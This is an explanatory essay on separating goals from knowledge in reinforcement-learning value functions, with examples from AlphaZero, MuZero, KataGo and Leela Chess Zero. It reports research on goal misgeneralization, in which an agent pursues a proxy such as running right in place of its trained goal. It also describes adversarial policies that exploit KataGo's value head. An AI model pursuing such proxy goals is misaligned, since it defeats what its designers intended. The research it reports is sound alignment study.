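# Separating goals from knowledge in learned value functions

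## What does a learned value function contain?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives at each step. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Because most moves earn nothing at the time, many agents also learn a value function, which scores each situation by the reward to expect from there on. The score of a chess position depends both on what counts as a good result and on what tends to happen from similar positions. People who want to know a trained system's goals therefore care whether these two influences can be separated.

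### The parts of the model

The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, cuts time into steps. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. They depend only on the present state and action, never on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state it gives an action, or the odds of each action. Finally, a reward function r(s) attaches a number to each state. (Some authors attach rewards to actions or transitions instead, which changes little here.)

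An agent that looked only at its next reward would play chess very badly. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

return = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away adds 0.729 to the return. There is a separate dispute about whether γ is a mathematical convenience or part of the agent's goal.

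The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, meaning the average return over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Agents use Q to compare the available actions and take the one with the highest value.

In the formula for the return, everything after the first term is γ times the return from the next state. Averaging over next states gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

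V(s) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

E is the average over next states, weighted by their probability under the policy and the dynamics. So the value of a state is its own reward plus the average discounted value of the states that could come next.

### A corridor with a key

Suppose an agent walks through a corridor of four states: Start, Key, Goal and End. It picks up a key in the second state, uses it to enter the third, and stops at the fourth. Only Goal carries a reward, which is 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The values can be calculated backwards from End, which has value 0 because nothing follows it. Goal has value 1, from its own reward. Key has no reward but is one step before Goal, so its value is 0.9. Start is two steps before Goal, so its value is 0.81.

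| State | Own reward, r(s) | Discounted future, γ E[V(s′)] | Value, V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Key | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 1 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The key's value is almost as high as the goal's, though holding the key gives no reward. Suppose the agent could also stand still for a step at Key. Walking on would have a Q-value of 0.9 and waiting would have a Q-value of 0.81, because waiting leaves the agent in the same state, with a value of 0.9, one step later. Only this difference of 0.09, which comes from the one-step delay, makes the agent walk on instead of waiting at the key.

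### Two ways to learn the values

Anyone who knows the rewards and the dynamics can fill in the table by hand, but a learner usually starts out knowing neither and has to estimate V from experience.

One way is to wait for the outcome. The agent finishes a run, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and moves its estimate for that state some fraction α of the way towards the total. The other way, temporal-difference learning, does not wait. After a single step the agent compares its estimate for the state it has just left with the reward there plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached:

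V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracket is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and each update closes part of it.

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its evaluation of one position using its evaluation of the next. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal results for this kind of method. In Sutton's example, a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, putting the chance at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The temporal-difference method raises the estimate for days like Monday on Tuesday, while the conventional method changes the estimate only on Saturday, raising it if it rains and lowering it if it doesn't.

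Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 0 and α is 1, so that each update closes the whole gap. Learning from outcomes fills in the table after one walk, but temporal-difference learning takes three, because value moves back from the reward only one state per walk. On the first walk, only Goal changes, from 0 to 1, because Goal was still at 0 when the agent passed Key. On the second walk, Key rises to 0.9 because of Goal's new value, and on the third, Start rises to 0.81 because of Key's.

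The corridor example involves no randomness, so it does not show the advantage temporal-difference learning can have over learning from outcomes. Suppose a learner has eight recorded episodes and no discounting. One episode went from state A to state B and ended without any reward. The other seven began in B, and six of them ended with a reward of 1. Both methods value B at 0.75, because six of the eight visits to B led to a reward. They disagree about A. Learning from outcomes gives A a value of 0, because the only episode that passed through A ended without a reward. Temporal-difference learning, run over the same records until its values settle, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and B is worth 0.75. If the process is Markov, meaning that what follows B does not depend on how the agent reached it, 0.75 is the better forecast.

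Fitting a model of the dynamics to the eight episodes and then calculating the values inside that model would also give the second answer. The learner reaches the same estimates without building a model, and in this sense a learned value function contains knowledge of the world as well as a record of rewards. But it does not store this knowledge separately from the rewards, because the update adds r(s) to γV(s′) and stores only the total.

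### Ends and means in the equation

Philosophers have long distinguished what people want for its own sake from what they want because of what it leads to. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. His preference for avoiding pain is a terminal preference, meaning a preference for something as an end in itself. Instrumental value is the value a state has only because of what it leads to.

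In the Bellman equation, the first term, r(s), is the terminal part of a state's value, and the second, γ E[V(s′)], is the instrumental part. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) makes the same distinction. The reward function expresses a person's terminal goals, while a state that serves only as a means can have high value and no reward. In the corridor, all of Goal's value is terminal and all of Key's is instrumental. A state's value can also have both parts. If holding the key were itself worth 0.1 to the agent, Key would have a value of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, the same as Goal.

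The two terms respond differently to new information about the world. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if given penicillin and 0.3 otherwise, so these are the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug. If the person comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the expected utility of giving it falls, but the wish to save the sister does not change. Yudkowsky therefore places instrumental value in the person's beliefs about what leads to what.

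The same thing happens in the corridor if the lock jams half the time and sends the agent straight to End. Key's value drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and Start's from 0.81 to 0.405. Goal is still worth 1, and no entry in the reward column has changed.

De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome in much the same form, as its intrinsic value plus its expected impact on other outcomes. The impact is how much better or worse those other outcomes can be expected to go if the first one happens than if it does not. In his example, Miriam gets a flu shot. Being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her, but it has a good deal of instrumental value if she catches flu easily and almost none if she is immune anyway.

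The account so far describes an ideal learner. Whether real learners keep means and ends separate is an empirical question. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) discusses recent work suggesting that the human mind may represent both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes, whereas a plain value table stores only their sum.

### Reward, value, utility and goal

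Reward, value, utility and goal are easy to confuse. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts "confusing reward with value" first in a list of practical pitfalls. Reward is the number the agent receives at a step. Value is a forecast of the discounted total reward from a state onward. Utility, in economics and decision theory, is a number that ranks outcomes by preference. De Font-Reaulx points out that such a ranking cannot represent the reason behind it. For example, Miriam's utilities can show that she prefers being vaccinated, but not that she prefers it because of the flu. A goal is what an agent actually steers towards.

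*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines which goals a reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a whole sequence of observations and actions. It proves that these preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when they can be represented by a utility function in which the utility of a history is the reward of its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Four of the axioms are the classical conditions for rational preference under uncertainty, and the fifth governs the effect of delay. This recursion resembles the Bellman equation without the averaging over possible next steps. The averaging depends on the dynamics, so in this setting one can state a goal without knowing how the world works, but calculating value requires the dynamics.

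Bowling and colleagues also distinguish between preferences held by the agent and preferences held by a designer who uses an agent to pursue them. Most trained systems belong to the second case. The reward is then the designer's training signal, and the trained agent may be guided by something else.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this with a simple video game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the far right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

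Running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the reward favored one over the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that training can stop at any policy within some small margin of the best. If the situations that distinguish the two goals make up no larger a fraction of training than that margin, training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere.

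Here, r(s) can mean either how much an agent wants state s for its own sake, when we describe its preferences, or the reward the designer gives in s, when we describe a training run. The corridor is a good place to start because we stipulate that the two are the same there.

### What the table leaves open

The last column lists 0.81 for Start, 0.9 for Key, 1 for Goal and 0 for End. Can an observer who has only these four numbers tell that the agent does not care about keys?

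The observer hopes that the reward is identifiable, which means that unlimited data would determine it uniquely. The two terms of a sum are not identifiable from the total, since a total of 10 could come from 3 and 7 or from 5 and 5, however many times it is measured. The value of Key is such a total. An agent that ignored the future and got a reward of 0.81 for being at Start, 0.9 for holding the key and 1 for reaching the goal would have exactly the same value table. How much of the reward the observer can recover depends on what else the observer knows, such as the layout of the corridor or the size of γ.

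The two agents would diverge once the world changed. If the door were left open permanently, the first agent would have no more use for keys, while the second would still like them. Better information can correct a high score that rests on a mistaken belief about what keys open, but not one that rests on a liking for keys. People who want to know an AI system's goals are therefore asking how it will act in situations that its training did not cover. Many such systems compute value estimates that their developers can read directly, so those estimates are a natural place to look for goals.

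## What do AlphaZero-style systems keep apart, and what do they mix?

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of each game but no human games to study. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in all three, and it lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program. The rules specify how each move changes the board and how to score a finished game. AlphaZero had to learn how games tend to go from a given position, and it stored this knowledge in a neural network.

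### The value head and the search

The network takes a board position and returns two outputs. The policy head gives a probability p(a) for each possible move a. The value head gives a single number v, an estimate of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which looks for human chess concepts inside the network, uses the same two names.)

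Training begins with a game of self-play. When the game ends, the rules give a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training procedure pairs this result with positions from the game and adjusts the network to reduce a loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results, so the value head learns from outcomes rather than by temporal differences. The second term pulls the policy head towards π, the share of search visits each move received, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small.

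Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average result. With scores of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, that average is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. If White wins 40% of the games that follow from a position, draws 30% and loses 30%, the ideal v is 0.1. The percentages are knowledge and the scores express a preference, but the value head stores only the average that combines them.

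AlphaZero is simpler than the general case in that board games have no rewards before the end and no discounting. So r(s) is 0 for every unfinished position, and all of the position's value is instrumental. An extra queen, for example, is worth only what it adds to the chance of winning. But an observer learns this from the training setup, because v, like the corridor's value table, doesn't show it.

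AlphaZero does not simply play the move that the policy head prefers. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in a series of simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, always taking the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Here Q is the average of the evaluations found so far below that move, and U is a bonus for moves that deserve a further look:

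U(s,a) = c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

N is the total number of visits to all moves at that position, and n(a) is the number of visits to this move. The bonus is large for a move that the policy head rates highly and shrinks as that move gets more visits. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the value head evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the average for each move that led there. If the simulation reaches a finished game, the search uses the true result instead. In matches, AlphaZero then plays the move with the most visits.

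The preference over outcomes enters the search through the scores of finished games, and knowledge enters through the value head, but the value head's estimates also reflect that preference. If a programmer changed the scoring so that the checkmated player wins, the search would immediately avoid giving checkmate on the next move, because the rules would now score it −1. But if the value head had rated a position twenty moves from the end at 0.9, it would keep doing so until it was retrained, because it learned that value from games under the old scoring.

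### MuZero's separate reward output

DeepMind's next system, MuZero, learns without being given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it on the three board games, where it matched AlphaZero, and on 57 Atari games, where it set a new record. MuZero turns its observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A learned dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. Another function predicts the policy and the value. The training loss has separate terms for reward, value and policy.

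This separates the two terms that the Bellman equation adds together. A network of this kind trained on the corridor with the key would predict a reward of 0 and a value of 0.9 at Key, so an observer could see that the key is only a means. But the reward output predicts the training signal, so it shows what the designers rewarded to the extent that the network has learned it.

The separation lasts only as long as the simulation. A simulation of three steps gives this estimate:

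r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v

When MuZero looks three steps ahead, it evaluates the sequence of moves by adding three predicted rewards to a learned estimate of all later rewards. Someone who wanted MuZero to pursue a new goal could replace the three predicted rewards, but the learned estimate would still include the old rewards from the fourth step onwards.

In another respect, MuZero separates goals from knowledge less than AlphaZero does. When AlphaZero's search reaches a finished game, it uses the true result. MuZero's search has no fixed scoring rule and always uses learned predictions, even when a simulation runs past the end of the game.

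MuZero's knowledge also depends on the goal it had in training. The loss doesn't require the hidden state to record features that don't help predict reward, value or policy. If the color of a door never affected the score, the hidden state may omit it, and then MuZero cannot plan to reach red doors. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested trained models on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. The models' predictions got worse as the policy being evaluated moved away from the policies that had collected the training data. In normal play the policy head limits the effect of these errors by steering the search towards familiar actions, but a new goal would probably require unfamiliar ones.

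### KataGo counts points as well as wins

In Go, players score points for the parts of the board they occupy or surround, and the higher score wins. A win or loss alone gives a learner little help in finding its mistakes, because it doesn't show where on the board play went wrong. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, therefore gave his program KataGo extra outputs. One predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end, and another predicts the final difference in score. In shorter test runs, training without these two predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

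Whether the score prediction also affects what KataGo aims for is a point on which the literature disagrees. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, write that the outputs of KataGo's additional heads play no part in actual games and only speed up training. Wu's own paper contradicts this for the score. The search maximises the sum of two terms:

utility = sign(x) + c · f((x − x₀)/b), where f(y) = (2/π) arctan(y)

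Here x is the final lead in points and b is the width of the board. The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards a bigger lead, measured from x₀, the lead that the network predicts when the search begins. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. The search estimates the second term from the mean and variance of the predicted score, so the score prediction enters the objective. Wang and colleagues give two examples of unused outputs, the opponent's next move and the ownership of the board. Wu confirms that the prediction of the opponent's next move isn't used in play, and ownership doesn't appear in his formula.

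The extra term can change decisions. Suppose KataGo's predicted score is a 10-point win on a 19 × 19 board, and c is 0.5. A certain win by 10 points has a utility of 1. A risky plan would end in either a win by 29 points, with a utility of 1.25, or a loss by 9, with a utility of −1.25. A program that maximized only its chance of winning would choose the certain win. Under Wu's formula, the risky plan is better whenever its chance of success is above 90%.

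Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. The weight c lies outside the network, so a user could change how much each point counts without changing the network's predictions. But x₀ changes from one search to the next. A 29-point win has a utility of 1.25 when the predicted winning margin is 10 points, but 1 when it is 29, so no fixed table of rewards for final positions describes what KataGo maximises over a whole game.

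### Leela Chess Zero and the price of a draw

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's published design. At first it also had a single value output, in which a draw counted as half a win. As Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains, all its networks since July 2019 have instead predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately. (Haque (2021), in *Road to Perfection*, describes another later addition, an output that predicts how much longer the game will last.)

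The developers illustrate the difference with two drawn games from a computer chess championship. In one, Stockfish rated the position exactly even from move 22, while Lc0 put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50, because both sides still had good chances to win. In the other, Lc0 predicted a draw from early on. A single expected score close to zero would fit both games.

With w, d and l for the three probabilities and δ for the worth of a draw, the value of a position is:

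value = w + δd − l

In normal chess, δ is 0. In Armageddon chess, a tie-break format in which a draw counts as a win for Black, δ is −1 from White's point of view. The table applies both values of δ to a guaranteed draw, an even chance of winning or losing, and a sample output that the developers printed, read here as a forecast for White.

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if δ = 0 | Value if δ = −1 |
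|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain draw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Even gamble | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample output | 0.395 | 0.324 | 0.281 | 0.114 | −0.21 |

In normal chess the certain draw and the even gamble both have a value of 0. Once a draw counts as a loss, White should clearly prefer the gamble. Nobody could work that out from the old single output, which was 0 in both cases, but with three outputs it takes one line of arithmetic and no retraining. The probabilities hold the knowledge and δ holds the preference. (They are a small example of successor features, which store forecasts of chosen features of the future separately from the weights that someone puts on them.)

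Lc0's developers added an adjustable draw score in March 2020, but reported in a later post that it had not worked as well as they hoped. Turning it on had little effect on Lc0's choice of openings, and its Armageddon results also suffered because White has too slim a chance of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position. The second problem comes from chess itself, so no way of storing preferences would remove it.

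The first problem probably comes from the design. The three probabilities are forecasts of how the game will end if both sides keep playing as Lc0 did in training, when a draw was worth 0. They don't estimate what would happen if White played for a win at any cost.

Suppose White can choose between two positions. The forecast for the quiet one is a 10% chance of a win, 80% of a draw and 10% of a loss. For the sharp one it is 25%, 50% and 25%. If a draw counts as a loss, the quiet position is worth −0.8 and the sharp one −0.5, so the search picks the sharp one. But perhaps the quiet position allows a reckless attack that wins 45% of the time and loses otherwise. The attack hardly affects the forecast, because a player content with a draw would never try it. With the attack, the quiet position is worth −0.1 and is the better choice.

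The search partly makes up for this. Inside the tree, it chooses moves using the new draw score, and the forecasts are based on the old style of play only beyond the tree. In the opening, however, nearly the whole game lies beyond the tree, which would explain why the draw score had so little effect there.

The policy head is another obstacle because it learned which moves were good under the old scoring. The search gives most of its early visits to moves the policy head rates highly. A move with a policy probability of 1% starts with one-fiftieth of the exploration bonus that a move at 50% gets. The developers say the settings introduced in version 0.30.0 do not affect the policy, and they advise users to let the search examine at least 10,000 positions.

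One of those settings is contempt, a chess term for playing as if the opponent were weaker. The user enters the rating difference between the two players, and Lc0 adjusts its predicted chances of a win, a draw and a loss to match. Contempt therefore changes the knowledge rather than the preference, which the draw score sets. Changing either setting can still lead to the same move, as in the earlier choice between a certain draw and an even gamble. If δ drops to −0.2, the draw is worth −0.2 and the gamble is still worth 0. If contempt instead raises the gamble's chance of success to 60%, the gamble is worth 0.2 and the draw is still worth 0. Lc0 takes the gamble in both cases, so someone who saw only its moves could not tell which setting the user had changed.

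### Turner and gwern on what AlphaZero optimises

When someone changes the scoring in Lc0's search, the search follows one preference near the root of the tree but evaluates positions with forecasts shaped by another. Even when the scoring is unchanged, it is debatable whether a search over learned estimates pursues the true reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and the pseudonymous essayist gwern argued about this in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024).

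In the post, Turner holds that reward is a tool for adjusting a network's parameters, and that training with it does not generally produce a system that seeks reward. Gwern objected that AlphaZero is an obvious exception because it plans. Turner replied that training a network to estimate the reward and then searching over its estimates does not make the whole system optimise the reward itself. The system might instead optimise something that correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. He would concede the point if the system's performance came mostly from a search that used the reward directly, but he thinks AlphaZero's does not.

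Gwern answered that tree search is optimal in the limit. A tree that keeps growing eventually contains the whole game, and because the rules score every ending, the network's mistakes no longer matter. On this view the network is a cache, a store of approximate results that the search would otherwise have to compute, and adding one does not change the purpose of the calculation. If capturing a piece loses the game, a deeper search will reveal this and avoid the capture.

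He also pointed out that Go programs rewarded only for winning give away points when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. This shows that they give no weight to the margin. But it doesn't decide the dispute, because Turner's account predicts the same behavior. A value head that learned from wins and losses would give no weight to the margin either.

Another commenter on the post took a middle position, saying that such agents combine a search that directly maximises reward with learned rules of thumb that guide that search. Turner agreed with much of the comment.

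### What a limited search can correct

Gwern's argument about the limit is correct for AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues also state that in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, this kind of search converges to the value of perfect play. But a real search stops early. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 ways to play one move and one reply, more than the 800 simulations that AlphaZero runs per move in training. In the middle of a game, few simulations reach an ending, so nearly every value in the tree comes from the value head.

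This argument doesn't fully apply to MuZero, because its search never uses the true result. With unlimited simulations, it would find the best play according to its learned model. In Go, the model was good enough that searching for up to a hundred times longer than in training kept improving play. In Atari, the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect model errors are the reason.

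Even a limited search can be much better than the estimates it uses. Silver and colleagues argue that the errors in these estimates tend to cancel out because AlphaZero averages over many positions. This works if some estimates are too high and others too low, but if the value head makes the same error about every position in a part of the tree, the average will have that error too.

Wang and colleagues found such a case in KataGo. They trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's predicted chance of winning is above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture.

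| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at the first of these settings. The last setting takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo lost less often with more search, as gwern predicts, but the limit can be far away, since it still lost most of its games even at ten million positions per move.

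Further training, the other way to correct a value head, also helped only partly. KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way, and the original adversary then lost nearly every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the new KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

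Turner is therefore right that at any realistic depth, the learned estimate decides much of what the system does. But this evidence does not support his suggestion that the system might be pursuing some other goal. As with the corridor's keys, better information should correct a mistaken belief about rings of stones but not a liking for them. With more search, KataGo predicted decisive positions more accurately and lost less often, which points to a mistaken belief. Deeper search can test this in AlphaZero and KataGo because the rules score the finished games. The test is weaker in MuZero because deeper search only relies further on the same network.

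The value head can also disagree with the policy head of the same network. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4 × 4 version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, so the result of perfect play is known from any position. In tic-tac-toe, the researchers compared the value head's prediction with the true result for every legal position. The program played perfectly, yet for some positions the value head confidently predicted a loss where the player to move could force a win, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that were rare or absent in training. In many cases the policy head chose the winning move while the value head predicted defeat.

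This can happen because the training loss has separate terms for the value and the policy, and none that makes them agree. The search then hides the problem by steering play away from these positions. To find more of them in the larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play the move it rated worst and collected the endgame positions it misjudged. They found about 10,000 in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and more than 50,000 in Connect Four.

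Grupen and colleagues also measure overall disagreement by comparing the policy head with a second policy derived from the values of the next positions. This measure can show disagreement even when the heads agree, because values only range from −1 to 1, which keeps the second policy from being very decisive. If one of nine moves wins and the other eight lose, a perfect value head would give the winning move a probability of just 48%, while a perfect policy head would give it 100%. The measure would be 0.73, although the two heads agree completely. They report an average of 1.41 for the misjudged 4 × 4 positions, so some of that may not be real disagreement. The finding that one head picks a winning move in some positions where the other predicts a loss does not depend on this measure.

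The policy head also has faults. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which AlphaZero also had to play without search, directly from the policy head, and it no longer played optimally. Search does not always make up for such faults. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested the full system on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take turns eating a chocolate bar with one poisoned square. The system played both games well but not perfectly. When they added correct moves from a solver to the training, it played Chomp perfectly and Connect Four almost perfectly.

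The researchers could tell that a strange value was a mistake because all of these games have a known reward and a known right answer. When a tic-tac-toe network predicts a loss but plays the winning move, someone who saw only the value head's output would be wrong about what the program was going to do.

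## Can the reward be calculated back from a value function?

An observer who knows the dynamics, the policy and the discount factor can calculate the reward exactly, provided the values are exact too. Moving the discounted future to the other side of the Bellman equation leaves the reward alone:

r(s) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

In the corridor with the key, γ is 0.9. Key has a value of 0.9 and leads to Goal, which has a value of 1. The reward for holding the key is therefore 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The same subtraction gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 for Start and 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 for Goal. Only Goal is rewarded, so the key has value to this agent only because it leads there.

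The answer depends on getting the other facts right. With γ at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the formula returns −0.05 for Key, a mild dislike of keys. The policy matters because V describes what happens under one particular way of acting. Suppose the agent dawdles, and at each step spent at Key it waits half the time. Key's value drops to about 0.818. An observer who assumes that the agent always walks on gets 0.818 − 0.9 = −0.082 and mistakes dawdling for a dislike of keys. (A wrong picture of the dynamics does similar damage, and an agent's own beliefs about them may be unknown.)

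When γ is below 1 and the policy is fixed, every table of values corresponds to exactly one reward and every reward to exactly one value function, so either can be calculated from the other. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) relies on this. To see why a reward can't have two different value functions under the same policy, suppose it did. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward, so the gap between them at any state would be γ times the average gap at the next states. With γ = 0.9, the largest gap could be no more than 0.9 times itself, so it must be zero.

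Calculating a reward from values also takes much less computation than learning the best Q-function for a reward, because it takes one step instead of a whole run of learning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this by estimating a range of plausible Q-functions and converting it directly into a range of plausible rewards. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for agents trained on enough different goals, the same equation can also yield the dynamics when the rewards are known.

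### What V loses and Q keeps

The Q-function has its own version of the formula:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

V(s′) is the average of the next state's Q-values under the policy, so Q and the policy are enough to calculate V. At Key, walking on has a Q-value of 0.9 and waiting has 0.81. The rewards are 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for walking on and 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 for waiting.

Now suppose that waiting at Key gives a reward of 0.05. Waiting for a step is then worth 0.86, still less than 0.9, so the agent walks on as before and V doesn't change anywhere. But Q(Key, wait) rises to 0.86, and the formula returns the reward of 0.05. In general, we can calculate only the average reward of the actions that the policy takes from V.

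This loss matters only if the reward depends on the action. If the reward depends on the state alone, the value function of any known policy determines it uniquely (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

### The theorem for Q-functions

Skalse and colleagues mainly study a more general kind of reward, R(s,a,s′), which can also depend on the state that the agent reaches. They prove that, with the dynamics, the policy and γ held fixed, two such rewards have the same Q-function exactly when, for every state and action,

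E[R₁(s,a,s′)] = E[R₂(s,a,s′)]

A Q-function determines the expected reward of each action but not how that reward is spread over the possible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues call a change in the spread "S′-redistribution". The theorem covers the Q-function of any policy, including the best one. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it is the same for every outcome, so the Q-function determines it completely.

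The faulty lock jams half the time and sends the agent to End. Walking on from Key then has a Q-value of 0.45, all of it due to the reward of 1 at Goal, so the step from Key must have an expected reward of 0. Every row of this table satisfies that condition, so the Q-value doesn't determine which row is correct.

| Reward if the door opens | Reward if the lock jams | Average with the faulty lock | Average with a repaired lock |
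|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The last row's reward gives a penalty for opening doors and a bonus for jammed locks. With the faulty lock, the penalty and bonus cancel, and an agent with this reward walks on like the others. After the lock is repaired, walking on is worth −2 + 0.9 = −1.1, so the agent stays at Key forever.

Outcomes that cannot happen have no weight in the average, so their rewards could take any value without changing the Q-function. If the lock never jams, for example, the Q-function contains no information about the reward for a jam.

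### Carrying the reward to a new environment

The repaired lock is an example of a general result. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward R₁, any old and new dynamics, and any function L(s,a), there is a reward R₂ that has the same Q-function as R₁ under the old dynamics but gives an expected reward of L(s,a) under the new dynamics wherever the two dynamics differ.

In the proof, R₂ has to satisfy two linear equations for each state and action, one weighted by the old probabilities and one by the new. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. For the lock, the old equation makes the two rewards negatives of each other, and the new one can set the reward for opening the door to any number.

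If the dynamics change in enough places, the reward recovered from a Q-function may be consistent with the agent wanting anything in the new environment. The same is true of anything else calculated from a Q-function, including many kinds of policy. This is a problem for people who want to predict how a system will act outside its training.

The theorem describes only what the data permit, though. A sensible method might well choose the top row of the table, where the step from Key has no reward, but that preference comes from the method, since the Q-function fits all three rows equally well.

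Assuming that reward depends only on the state and action makes the answer unique, but that answer may be wrong if the environment changes. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when it goes through the door. The faulty lock opens half the time, so the expected reward for walking on from Key is 0.5. After the lock is repaired, it should be 1, but the recovered figure is still 0.5 because it includes the faulty lock's chance of opening. A reward that depends only on the state avoids this problem, because Goal is worth 1 however often the agent gets there. However, the observer must already know whether the agent's preferences have that form.

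### IQ-Learn

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behavior. Many methods repeatedly train a policy on a guessed reward, compare the result with the expert and adjust the guess. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) instead learns a single Q-function from the expert's demonstrations and calculates both the policy and the reward from it.

IQ-Learn uses soft Q-functions, which describe an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy for such an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), so better actions are likelier but no action has a probability of zero. The value of a state under this policy is

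V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

and the reward is again Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, each soft Q-function corresponds to exactly one state-action reward and each reward to one soft Q-function. Searching for a Q-function is therefore as good as searching for a reward.

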